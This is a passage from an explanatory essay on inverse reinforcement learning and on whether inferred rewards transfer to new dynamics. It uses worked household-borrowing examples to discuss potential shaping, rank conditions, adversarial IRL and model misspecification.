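The rival reward describes a very different household, which enjoys borrowing but dreads default. It also borrows 38 percent of the time, so no amount of data on these choices could distinguish the two households.

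Suppose the government now declares a debt moratorium, which cuts the probability of default after borrowing to 0.1. Households don't care about default under the true reward, so their behaviour doesn't change. But an analyst who had inferred the rival reward would value borrowing at 1.4 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.22 and predict that about 55 percent of households will borrow. A finance ministry might then drop the moratorium for fear of a borrowing boom that would never have happened. If the rival reward were the true one and the analyst had inferred the other, the analyst would fail to predict a real boom.

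The range of possible predictions is wider still. Let d be the reward for a year in default. For any d, rewards of 1 − 0.9d for saving and 0.5 − 4.5d for borrowing reproduce the 38 percent exactly. After the moratorium, saving is worth 0.5 + 3.6d more than borrowing. The predicted share who borrow is then 79 percent if d = −0.5 and 23 percent if d = 0.2. Past behaviour alone is therefore consistent with any share between 0 and 100 percent. An analyst who assumes that nobody enjoys being in default can rule out positive values of d, and then the share can't fall below 38 percent.

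### Potential shaping

The rival reward comes from a general recipe called potential shaping, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Give every state s an arbitrary number h(s), its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

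r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

To see that behaviour stays the same, suppose that the value of every state rises by its potential. The value of action a is then

r′(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) + h(s′)] = Q(s, a) + h(s)

The potentials of next year's states cancel, so every action available in state s gains the same amount, h(s). The differences between actions don't change, so the softmax probabilities don't either. By the soft Bellman equation, V(s) also rises by h(s), as supposed. In the household example, h is −2 for default and 0 for the other two states.

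Under the softmax rule, this is the only ambiguity for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. An analyst can pick any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will yield those values together with the observed behaviour. A model with a million states therefore leaves a million numbers undetermined. Adding the same constant to every reward is the only one of these changes that is harmless under all dynamics.

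The shaping term causes errors because it depends on the dynamics, P. The analyst averages the potentials over the old dynamics and stores the result as a fixed part of the reward. The reward of 1.4 for borrowing is the true 0.5 plus 0.9, which exactly offsets a 50 percent risk of default. After the moratorium the risk is only 10 percent, but the simulated household still receives the full 0.9.

The same term would be harmless if the analyst wrote it as a function of the next state. Borrowing would then have a reward of 0.5 if the household stayed sound and 2.3 if it defaulted, and the extra 1.8 would cancel the cost of default. After the moratorium, borrowing would be worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (2.3 − 1.8), which is still 0.5. But under the old dynamics both versions average 1.4, so past choices give the analyst no reason to prefer the harmless one.

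### Observing people under two sets of dynamics

If the analyst could observe households after the moratorium as well, their borrowing would settle the matter. A share of 38 percent would mean that d is 0, and a share of 55 percent that it is −0.2. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this approach succeeds in general. They assume that two people, or two groups, have the same reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. Under the softmax rule with unit noise, the reward must then satisfy

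r(s, a) = log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

r(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The analyst observes the choice probabilities π and the dynamics P, and takes the discount factors as known. That leaves the values V₁ and V₂, which are two unknown numbers per state. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The rank of this system is the number of equations that add something new. With n states the unknowns number 2n, but since adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, the best possible rank is 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if, and only if,

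rank of the rows [ I − β₁P₁ᵃ   I − β₂P₂ᵃ ], stacked over all actions a, = 2n − 1

where Pᵃ is the table of transition probabilities under action a and I is the identity matrix. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in 2021, but in a form that is hard to check. The new version takes a few lines of code.

The household example fails the test even with the moratorium. With three states, the rank should be 5, but it is only 4. From both periods, we can learn how the household feels about default, but not the size of any bonus it gets equally from saving and borrowing. The bonus can't affect a decision that the household makes only once, so it doesn't change predictions about default risk. It would matter under a bankruptcy law that returned defaulters to the starting position after a year, because they would collect it again. Under that law, the same softmax calculation gives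 53 percent borrowing without a bonus and 64 percent with a bonus of 1.

A variant of the condition covers people who face the same dynamics but differ in patience. It requires only that different actions lead to different enough next states. All versions make the strong assumption that the two groups want the same things, and the regional differences in the Google Maps study suggest how strong it is. Comparing the same households before and after a reform is safer, unless the event that prompted the reform also changed what they wanted.

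Rolland and colleagues also show that some rewards cannot be inferred however many groups the analyst observes. This happens whenever the state includes something that evolves regardless of what people do, such as the weather or, for a single household, the stock market. A household may be happier in a boom than in a slump, but if this affects all its options equally, the analyst cannot infer it from the household's choices. This doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as the household still can't influence the boom, but it can matter a great deal when judging whether a policy makes people better off.

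Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features makes it easier to identify, because there are fewer unknowns. But if the true reward depends on something the features don't capture, the analyst may recover a unique reward that is wrong.

### When the two sets of dynamics are too similar

Any difference in dynamics, however small, is enough to satisfy the rank condition. Suppose the moratorium cut the risk of default after borrowing from 50 to 49 percent. Algebraically, this is as informative as a cut to 10 percent. But with the smaller cut, the true reward predicts that 37.8 percent of households borrow and the rival predicts 38.2 percent, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about one percentage point in a sample of 10,000 households. With the larger cut, a hundred households would usually be enough to tell the rewards apart. Analysts also have to estimate the dynamics,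 and Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in those estimates can change the computed rank.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme example. People move between two states, one worth 1 per period and the other worth nothing. Their actions have no effect on where they go next under one set of dynamics, and almost none under a second. They therefore choose more or less at random, and a reward with the sign reversed, which makes the good state the bad one, explains their behaviour almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds. Under a third set of dynamics, in which actions do matter, a decision rule based on the reversed reward falls about 4.8 short of the best attainable total.

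Their remedy is to measure how different the dynamics are. Picture all the rewards that fit behaviour under the first dynamics as a line, and those that fit under the second as another line. The true reward lies where they cross. With finite data each line has some thickness, and if the lines are nearly parallel the region where they overlap is long and thin, so that a reward inside it can be far from the truth. The angle between them, which the paper generalises to higher dimensions under the name principal angles, determines how far. If observed behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward under both dynamics, then under any other dynamics the loss is at most

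ε = ε̂ / [ c sin²(θ/2) ]

where θ is the relevant angle and c depends on the amount of noise in people's choices, the discount factor and other features of the problem. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound. The researchers tested the idea on a simulated grid in which wind pushes an agent off course. They learned a reward from agents in a north wind and an east wind, then tried it in a south wind and with the controls rearranged. As the theory predicts, the reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger and the angle was therefore larger.

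A similar result shows that when an analyst has observed behaviour under only one set of dynamics, the inferred reward transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the old ones. This gives some mathematical support to economists' habit of trusting their models for small policy changes.

These bounds are of little use as numerical guarantees. With the usual softmax noise, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. The bounds can still help an analyst choose which data to look for, because they show that a second period with very different dynamics is more useful than many more observations from nearly the same ones.

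### Predictions that do not require the reward

Many governments have data from only one policy regime. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that this is sometimes enough. A prediction is identified if every reward that fits the data yields the same one, and they derive the exact condition for almost any change an analyst might want to simulate. The household example has cases of both kinds:

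| Policy | Share who borrow, true reward | Share who borrow, rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 38% | 38% |
| Fee that lowers the reward from borrowing by 0.3 | 31% | 31% |
| Subsidy that raises the reward from borrowing by half | 44% | 55% |
| Moratorium | 38% | 55% |

The fee lowers the value of borrowing by 0.3 under either reward, and the data already determine the difference in value to which it applies. The subsidy is a percentage of the immediate reward from borrowing, which the data don't determine, so it is worth 0.25 under the true reward and 0.7 under the rival. More generally, the data identify predictions when the reward changes by an amount known in advance, or when an option is removed and the dynamics stay the same. They usually don't when the reward changes by a percentage, when one group is given the preferences of another, or when the dynamics change.

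Even for the fee, applying the condition poses a practical problem, because a government sets fees in money and the analyst must convert that money into units of reward. The conversion requires a price or return that varied in the past and that people responded to.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues' main empirical example is American farmland. Each year the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model by Scott set some of these switching costs to zero because there was little evidence on their size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead estimated the costs from land resale prices, and their tests rejected the zeros. The two models still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax. Using resale prices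 requires assumptions about land markets, so the new model is open to dispute too. Still, the disagreement shows that a government shouldn't rely on Scott's model to predict the effect of a fertiliser tax, though it could use the model to predict the effect of a change in crop returns.

A simulated market shows how a harmless-looking assumption can distort predictions about a new policy. Data on when firms enter and leave a market can't separate the cost of entering, the running costs and the scrap value a firm recovers on leaving, so analysts commonly set one of them to zero. The model fits the data perfectly whether they choose running costs or scrap value, but the choice changes the predicted effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. If they set running costs to zero, firms look very profitable, and only high entry costs and high scrap values can explain why firms don't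 enter more often. The subsidy is then large, and simulated firms enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If they set scrap value to zero instead, estimated entry costs can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can be in the wrong direction.

Past behaviour can be used to predict how people would respond to some changes in dynamics. Suppose the reward has a fixed part, such as switching costs, and a part that depends in a known way on market conditions, such as crop prices. If this description is correct and market conditions have varied enough, the analyst can predict how people would respond to more volatile prices. Most published simulations of this type are therefore more reliable than the general result suggests. Responses to a moratorium are harder to predict because it changes the consequences of people's own actions. The same distinction applies to the policies Lickel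 wants to compare. An unexpected, one-off cash payment moves a household to a level of wealth at which the analyst may already have seen others make decisions, whereas suspending loan payments changes the consequences of borrowing.

Rolland and colleagues write that assessing a tax on financial transactions requires knowledge of investors' preferences for trading, which is too strong if the tax only adds a known cost to each trade. But a tax big enough to interest a government would probably also change how prices move, and then the analyst needs to know more about what investors want.

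A correct prediction of behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that estimating welfare correctly requires an extra condition, which additive changes such as the fee satisfy. For the moratorium, both the prediction and the welfare estimate are in doubt. The moratorium is worth nothing to the household under the true reward, but under the rival reward it raises the value of the household's position by about 0.34, or a third of the true value of saving.

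All of this takes the discount factor as known, although choices alone don't reveal it either. Most studies set it between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026). The paper shows that modest assumptions from economic theory can narrow it down, for instance that farmers gain more from a crop when its market is more profitable. For Iowa farmers who plant corn after corn about 40 percent of the time, this assumption puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, below the usual range. The paper also cites recent work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that uses similar restrictions to bound a prediction when the data can't determine it exactly. The earlier assumption that nobody enjoys default works in the same way.

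### The worst case

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study what can be inferred about the reward from one decision rule under each of the standard models of choice, including the softmax rule. They prove that, in the worst case, an inferred reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still fail under new dynamics or a new discount rate.

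One reason is that they let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. This adds an ambiguity that potential shaping doesn't cover. Suppose borrowing adds k to the household's reward if it ends in default and subtracts k if it stays sound. With a 50 percent risk of default, the two adjustments cancel out on average, so behaviour is the same for every k. After the moratorium they average −0.8k, and the predicted share of borrowers is 21 percent for k = 1 and 57 percent for k = −1. The same problem arises whenever the new probabilities differ from the old, because adjustments can always be chosen to average zero under the old ones and any desired amount under the new. If an action has three or more possible outcomes, even observing two sets of dynamics is no longer enough in general, since some adjustments average zero under both.

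The rival reward gives a wrong prediction under a new discount rate even without such payments. If the analyst applied it to households with a discount factor of 0.5, default would count for much less in their decisions, and the analyst would predict that 53 percent borrow, whereas the true reward still gives 38 percent.

The positive results escape the theorem by assuming or observing more, or by promising less:

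| Result | Behaviour observed under | Reward may depend on | What the analyst can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolland and colleagues | Two dynamics that meet the rank condition, without error | State and action | Behaviour under any dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two groups | Two clearly different dynamics, with small errors | State and action | Approximate behaviour under any dynamics |
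| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one group | One set of dynamics, with small errors | State and action, within fixed limits | Approximate behaviour under similar dynamics |
| Kalouptsidi and colleagues | One set of dynamics, without error | State and action | Behaviour after certain changes, such as a known fee |
| Skalse and Abate | One set of dynamics, without error | State, action and next state | Nothing guaranteed under new dynamics or discount rates |

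The positive results on recovering a reward also depend on some randomness in people's choices. If every household always took the better action, the analyst would learn which action was better but not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain without this randomness.

Many of the rewards behind the worst case are absurd, such as one that makes default pleasant only for people who borrowed. An economist would be right to reject them, but would have to justify that judgement on grounds other than fit to past behaviour, because the absurd rewards fit just as well as the plausible ones.

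### People who respond to one another

So far each household has faced dynamics that don't depend on how others behave. But banks may respond to a moratorium by lending less, and a household's choice may depend on what it expects them to do. The analyst then may not be able to tell from past behaviour how much a reward depends on what others do. Suppose a firm earns 2 in a market when its rival stays out and nothing when the rival is in. If the rival is in half the time, the firm expects to earn 1, and it behaves just like a firm that earns 1 whether or not the rival is in. If a new policy halves the time the rival is in, the first firm expects 1.5 and the other still expects 1.

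In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026), two economists show that seeing people under more sets of dynamics can't resolve this. The analyst also has to see the rivals behave in different ways. If the model has M states and the rivals have B possible combinations of actions, and nothing restricts how payoffs depend on them, the analyst needs two sets of dynamics and at least

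(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

different patterns of rival behaviour. For two states and one rival that either enters or stays out, this makes three patterns. With ten states and two such rivals it makes five.

Patterns of rival behaviour can meet the required count but provide little information if they are very similar, such as entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The same is true of nearly identical dynamics. If rival behaviour varies a tenth as much, estimating payoffs with the same precision takes about a hundred times as much data when payoffs depend on each rival separately, and about ten thousand times as much when they depend on what two rivals do jointly.

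Liu and Lin checked whether US airline data could show how Southwest's presence on a route affects American Airlines' payoffs. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both carriers appeared, so its behaviour hardly varied. Even for the payoff difference the data measured best, the interval was 52.7 units wide, while the range of observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The exercise tests the data rather than estimating the airlines' actual payoffs, but the result is discouraging because economists have long studied markets of this kind.

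Even if we knew everyone's payoffs exactly, we could not always make a single prediction. If a route can support one airline but not two, either airline may end up serving it, and each outcome is stable. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, therefore calculate all the outcomes consistent with the data, allowing for payoffs that the data don't fix and for several stable outcomes under the same payoffs. They applied the method to airline entry, including changes to which carriers compete and to how profitable routes are, and the calculation took less than an hour on an ordinary computer. A government that uses this method to ask how many airlines a subsidy would attract may get a range instead of a number.

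## Learning rewards that carry over to new conditions

Lickel plans to infer her households' reward with adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) presented in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method restricts what the reward may depend on and aims to learn a transferable reward from behaviour under a single set of dynamics. A newer approach, active IRL, uses several sets of dynamics and selects the ones under which to observe people.

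### A simulated household against a classifier

Adversarial IRL trains two programs against each other. One is a simulated household that makes decisions. The other is a classifier that estimates the probability, D, that a given decision came from a real household. For action a in state s the classifier has the form

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / [ e^f(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the simulated household takes that action, and f is the function to learn. In each round the simulated household makes a batch of decisions, and the classifier adjusts f to tell them apart from the real ones. The simulated household then changes its decision rule to raise its score, log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D turns this score into f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term rewards randomness, as in the maximum-entropy argument, so the simulated household learns to follow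 the softmax rule with f as its reward.

Training ends when the simulated household behaves exactly like the real ones. The classifier can then do no better than chance, so D is one half everywhere and e^f equals π. This makes f the logarithm of the choice probabilities, the same reward that van der Laan and colleagues used. It in effect rewards doing what people did before. In the one-decision example, a household that pursued this reward would borrow 38 percent of the time under any credit rules.

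Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the analyst keeps. The h terms have the form of potential shaping, and the analyst discards them after training. The analyst hopes that h captures everything that depends on the old dynamics.

It does so under certain conditions, and the argument is short. Under the softmax rule, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, and each action leads to one certain next state s′. Then at the end of training f must equal r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), and rearranging gives

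g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = β [ V(s′) − h(s′) ]

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same in all the states that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if both can follow the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If every pair of states is linked, V − h is the same everywhere, so g differs from r only by a constant and transfers to any dynamics.

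### What the theorem assumes

The strictest condition is that people care only about the state they are in, not what they do there. In the one-decision household example, borrowing carries the higher risk of default. If the household's reward can't depend on its action, only a dislike of default can explain why it borrows just 38 percent of the time, and that dislike has to be worth about 0.14 a year. The restriction therefore picks out a single reward from the many that fit. But when a moratorium makes the risk of default the same whether or not a household borrows, that reward predicts that 50 percent of households will borrow, while the true figure is still 38 percent.

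Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward can work under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. If a household dislikes the act of borrowing itself, its true reward depends on the action, but that reward is still correct under any dynamics.

Fu and colleagues also state their main theorem for uncertain outcomes, but in that form it is false. Suppose people move at random between a good state and a bad one whatever they do. The two states are linked, since either can follow from each, but we can't tell from people's choices which state they prefer, so every possible g fits. The proof wrongly requires all the states that can follow s to have the same potential, when under uncertainty only the average potential has to be the same for each action. Their separate result on what the algorithm recovers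 assumes that outcomes are certain, as does the argument above, but job losses and broken boilers make household finances uncertain.

### The maze and the ant

The original experiments were nonetheless impressive for 2017. In each one, Fu and colleagues trained a program on a known reward, recorded its behaviour, inferred a reward from the recording, changed the dynamics, and trained a new program on the inferred reward.

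The first experiments used small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and matched its performance under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

Next, a point had to reach a goal in a maze where the way round a wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The other methods, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), kept heading for the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL trains a similar classifier but recovers only a decision rule.

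The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to find a new gait. With the state-only reward, it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring an average of 130 over five runs. GAIL's decision rule, which was nearly optimal on the healthy ant, scored −59, and an earlier adversarial IRL method scored about −44. The inferred reward was enough to get the ant moving, but its score was less than half the 316 achieved by training on the true reward.

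The restriction also lowers performance when conditions stay the same. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the version with a state-action reward scored 1,840, slightly above the program it was imitating, while the state-only version scored 892.

### Later attempts to make rewards transfer

Later researchers often got worse results from adversarial IRL than Fu and colleagues had. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) attribute this to forgetting as well as shaping. As the simulated agent improves, the classifier trains on better and better attempts and stops recognising bad ones. In one of their tests, GAIL's final classifier gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good. An agent learning from scratch starts out behaving poorly, so such rewards would discourage it from improving. Fu and colleagues had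 already noticed the problem, and also trained the classifier on attempts from the previous 20 rounds.

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages classifiers saved throughout training. To deal with shaping, it compresses the state and the action into two codes and penalises any information in them that helps predict the next state. The reward can still depend on the action, but it should contain little information about the old dynamics.

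DARL was tested on four simulated robots, with gravity varying from about half to nearly twice its normal strength. In 91 to 94 percent of cases, DARL's learned reward agreed with the true reward on whether a training step had improved the robot's behaviour. The reward from state-only adversarial IRL agreed in 29 to 61 percent of cases, roughly the rate expected by chance. However, DARL has no theorem like Fu and colleagues'. It is also sensitive to the size of the penalty, because too small a penalty leaves the old dynamics in the reward and too large a one removes useful information.

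Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the original method. They replace the condition on linked states with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state, averaged over the actions people take. With n states, they claim that a state-only reward transfers if and only if

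rank(P − I) = n − 1

An analyst who doesn't know P can ask how often a random matrix would meet the rank condition. One of the matrix's singular values is always zero because each row of P sums to one, and the rank falls short if any other is also zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every possible row is equally likely, the others are very probably close to one when there are many states. The result still holds with a few barriers between states, although in their simulations the values moved away from one as the barriers widened. They conclude that the dynamics are rarely the obstacle and that poor transfer comes from the learning algorithms.

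This conclusion doesn't follow. The example of people moving at random between a good and a bad state passes the rank test, yet we can't infer what they want from their choices. Averaging over actions discards the crucial information about whether different actions lead to different states. The random matrices are also a poor model of household finances, because they let almost any state lead directly to almost any other, whereas a household with a paid-off home rarely defaults the next year.

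Separate experiments support Zhang and colleagues' practical advice, which is to infer the reward with an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, then train the new agent with one that reuses old experience. In three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, whereas rewards inferred with reused experience transferred badly. It also beat the method of Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *OPIRL*, had reported good transfer using Fu and colleagues' classifier while reusing old experience to save simulation time. So the choice of training algorithm can decide whether an inferred reward transfers, which should worry anyone hoping to interpret that reward as what people want.

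### Would the household project's reward transfer?

The poster for Lickel's project proposes a reward that depends on both states and actions. Fu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a reward, because g can then absorb any amount of shaping, and discarding h no longer removes it. Their results on random problems show how badly this can turn out. If the survey data came from a single set of credit rules, adversarial IRL would give Lickel no good reason to expect the reward to hold under a moratorium.

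She could restrict the reward to states, such as a household's wealth, debts and housing. But people presumably enjoy spending money, and how much they spend is a choice rather than a state. Recording last year's choice and circumstances as part of this year's state would technically meet the restriction, but relabelling the data adds no information, so the ambiguity returns.

DARL allows a reward to depend on actions, but it may remove parts of the reward that should stay. If a household dislikes being a borrower whatever the consequences, its reward should include that dislike. But whether a household borrowed is an excellent predictor of its debt next year, and DARL penalises this kind of predictive information.

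More varied data would help more than a better algorithm. Lickel's survey covers the whole euro area, where rules on bankruptcy and mortgages differ between countries. If the consequences of borrowing and saving differ enough between two countries to meet the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, data from both can determine a reward over states and actions up to a constant. This assumes that households in both countries have the same reward.

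If the assumption of shared tastes is false, an analyst can infer the wrong reward and mispredict the effect of a policy. Suppose one country has the default risks of the earlier example before the moratorium, and 38 percent of its households borrow. Another has the risks that followed the moratorium, and 55 percent borrow. An analyst who assumes shared tastes will infer the rival reward, in which people dread default, and will predict that a moratorium in the first country raises borrowing to 55 percent. But perhaps nobody minds default and people in the second country are just more relaxed about debt, in which case the moratorium would not change borrowing.

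With three countries, the analyst could infer the reward from two of them and predict choices in the third. A bad prediction would show that the tastes or the estimated dynamics are wrong, but not which.

### Choosing where to observe people

Surveys are expensive, so it matters which countries an analyst studies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) offers a method for choosing them. Earlier work by two of its co-authors, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, showed that two sets of dynamics help little if they are too similar.

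The analyst starts with a list of available dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In a warm-up phase, the analyst observes people under each set of dynamics in turn, until the estimated weights are roughly right. After that, the analyst always goes where the estimate is least informed. For dynamics P, let the matrix H_P measure how strongly behaviour responds to small changes in the weights, and let H_k be the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far. The information gain of P is

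g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v)

where v is any change in the weights that the observations so far can detect. In words, the analyst considers every such error in the reward, and compares how clearly it would show up in behaviour under P with how clearly it would have shown up already. The gain is the largest of these ratios, and the next observation comes from the dynamics with the largest gain. (This g has nothing to do with the reward g in adversarial IRL.)

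Suppose households in three countries have the same tastes, but borrowers default 50 percent of the time in one country, 49 percent in another and 10 percent in the third. After the analyst has observed one household from each, and if the estimated reward equals the true one, the gains are 0.51, 0.49 and 1.00. The analyst therefore visits the 10 percent country next, then alternates between the 10 and 50 percent countries. The analyst never returns to the 49 percent country because it would add almost nothing. Visiting each country in turn would have used a third of the visits on it.

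Villin and colleagues measure transfer error as how much true reward a decision rule loses by being based on the inferred reward. After the warm-up, their bound on this error falls as 1/n, ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of rounds. The bound depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the data can reveal, not on how many sets of dynamics are available.

For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink with n. This term reflects parts of the reward that affect behaviour under the new dynamics but not under any of the available ones. For example, the bonus that households get equally from saving and borrowing affects their behaviour only under a bankruptcy law that gives defaulters a fresh start.

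The researchers tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They collected 100 demonstrations, choosing from ten sets of dynamics. The table gives the largest error, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in training. In one case the ten training dynamics differed from each other by similar amounts, and in the other some were near-duplicates and some were outliers.

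| How the researchers used the demonstrations | Evenly varied dynamics | Unevenly varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing actively made little difference when the dynamics were evenly varied, but a considerable difference when they weren't. The bottom two rows matter more for policy simulation, because a reward inferred under one set of dynamics did worse than copying behaviour. Inferring a reward can therefore make results worse when the data come from a single regime.

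The headline result, that active choice needs up to five times fewer demonstrations, comes from a set of 100 random mazes. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. But this version left out the warm-up that the mathematical guarantees require. The full method matched its accuracy only after about 60 demonstrations. The researchers can't calculate how long the warm-up should be, because that depends on the unknown reward, so they set it to a third of the demonstrations.

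The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An agent that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it is indifferent between all the other squares. Households that can't get credit may be informative in a similar way, since their choices show how they value their remaining options.

None of the transfer experiments in this line of work used people. Fu, Luo, Zhang, Villin and their colleagues used simulated robots, mazes or random problems, with demonstrations from programs that pursued a known reward. The researchers could therefore compare the inferred reward with the true one, which nobody can do for a household. The Google Maps study used real drivers, but it tested its rewards on later trips over the same road network.

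The guarantees for active IRL also assume that the demonstrators choose optimally apart from random noise, and that the analyst knows how much noise there is. If either assumption is wrong, the bound grows in proportion to how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal. The analyst must know the dynamics in each place before observing anyone there. A robotics lab can meet these conditions and change the dynamics at will. A finance ministry can't change bankruptcy law as an experiment, but it could use the method to decide which existing data to buy or which country to survey next. Villin and colleagues describe a variant that makes all the choices in advance, which would suit a survey with a fixed timetable.

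The assumption that people in different countries share the same tastes is again the weak point. When the available dynamics varied unevenly, the method concentrated on those that were informative about many others and on the one least like the rest. Among countries, that would be the one with the most unusual credit rules. Its people may also have unusual attitudes to debt, because voters who disapprove of borrowing may elect governments that restrict it. The method would then select the country where the assumption of shared tastes is least believable.

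## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

Choosing the right countries to study doesn't help an analyst who misunderstands how people there make decisions. Every method so far infers people's wants from their actions using an assumed link between the two, usually the softmax rule with a discount factor that the analyst picks. The model is misspecified when this link differs from the real one. Unlike ambiguity, misspecification can produce a wrong reward even when only one reward fits the data.

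### Impatience mistaken for taste

Suppose a household is deciding whether to buy a car. Buying brings an immediate benefit worth 1.5 to the household and a tax a year later that it dislikes by 2. The household is impatient, with a yearly discount factor of 0.5, so buying is worth 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 more than not buying. Under the softmax rule with unit noise, 62 percent of such households buy.

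The analyst knows how much households dislike the tax, but assumes a more typical discount factor of 0.95. From the same 62 percent, the analyst then infers that the car is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4. This overestimates how much households value the car, because they are more impatient than the analyst assumes. The error can't be detected from the data, because the fitted model reproduces the 62 percent exactly.

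Now the government collects the same tax at the time of purchase. For the real household, buying is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and only 38 percent buy. In the model, buying is worth 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the analyst predicts that 60 percent will buy. If the government relied on this forecast, it would collect 37 percent less than it expected. It would also underestimate the harm to buyers, since the change lowers the value of buying by 1 for the real household but by only 0.1 for the simulated one.

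The error appears only when the policy changes the timing of costs. If the government instead kept the old tax and added a small purchase fee worth 0.3, 55 percent would buy under both the true reward and the inferred one. A discount factor of 0.5 is extreme, but Hao and colleagues' range for Iowa corn farmers was also lower than most studies assume. If car buyers had a discount factor of 0.7, the true share after the change would be 47.5 percent, still far from 60 percent.

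### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which wrong assumptions are harmless under the three models of choice that most IRL methods use. In the optimal model, people always take the best action. In the Boltzmann model, they choose by softmax, but value the future as if they will choose perfectly from next year on. In the maximum causal entropy model, they also choose by softmax, but value the future using the soft Bellman equation, which accounts for the randomness of their own later choices.

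The two noisy models are easy to confuse, but they can lead an analyst to infer different rewards from the same behavior. Under the soft Bellman equation, a state that offers two equally good options is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a state that offers only one of them. Someone who follows this model will accept less reward to keep options open, and an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that the person likes the states with more options for their own sake.

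Skalse and Abate count a mistake as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all possible decision rules in the same order as the true reward, under the existing dynamics. They also consider a weaker standard that only requires the two rewards to agree on which decision rules are best.

| Assumed model | Harmless under the strict standard | Harmless under the weaker standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
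| Boltzmann | Wrong amount of noise | Any noise that leaves the best action the most likely one |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong amount of noise | Wrong amount of noise, and other mistakes that are hard to describe simply |

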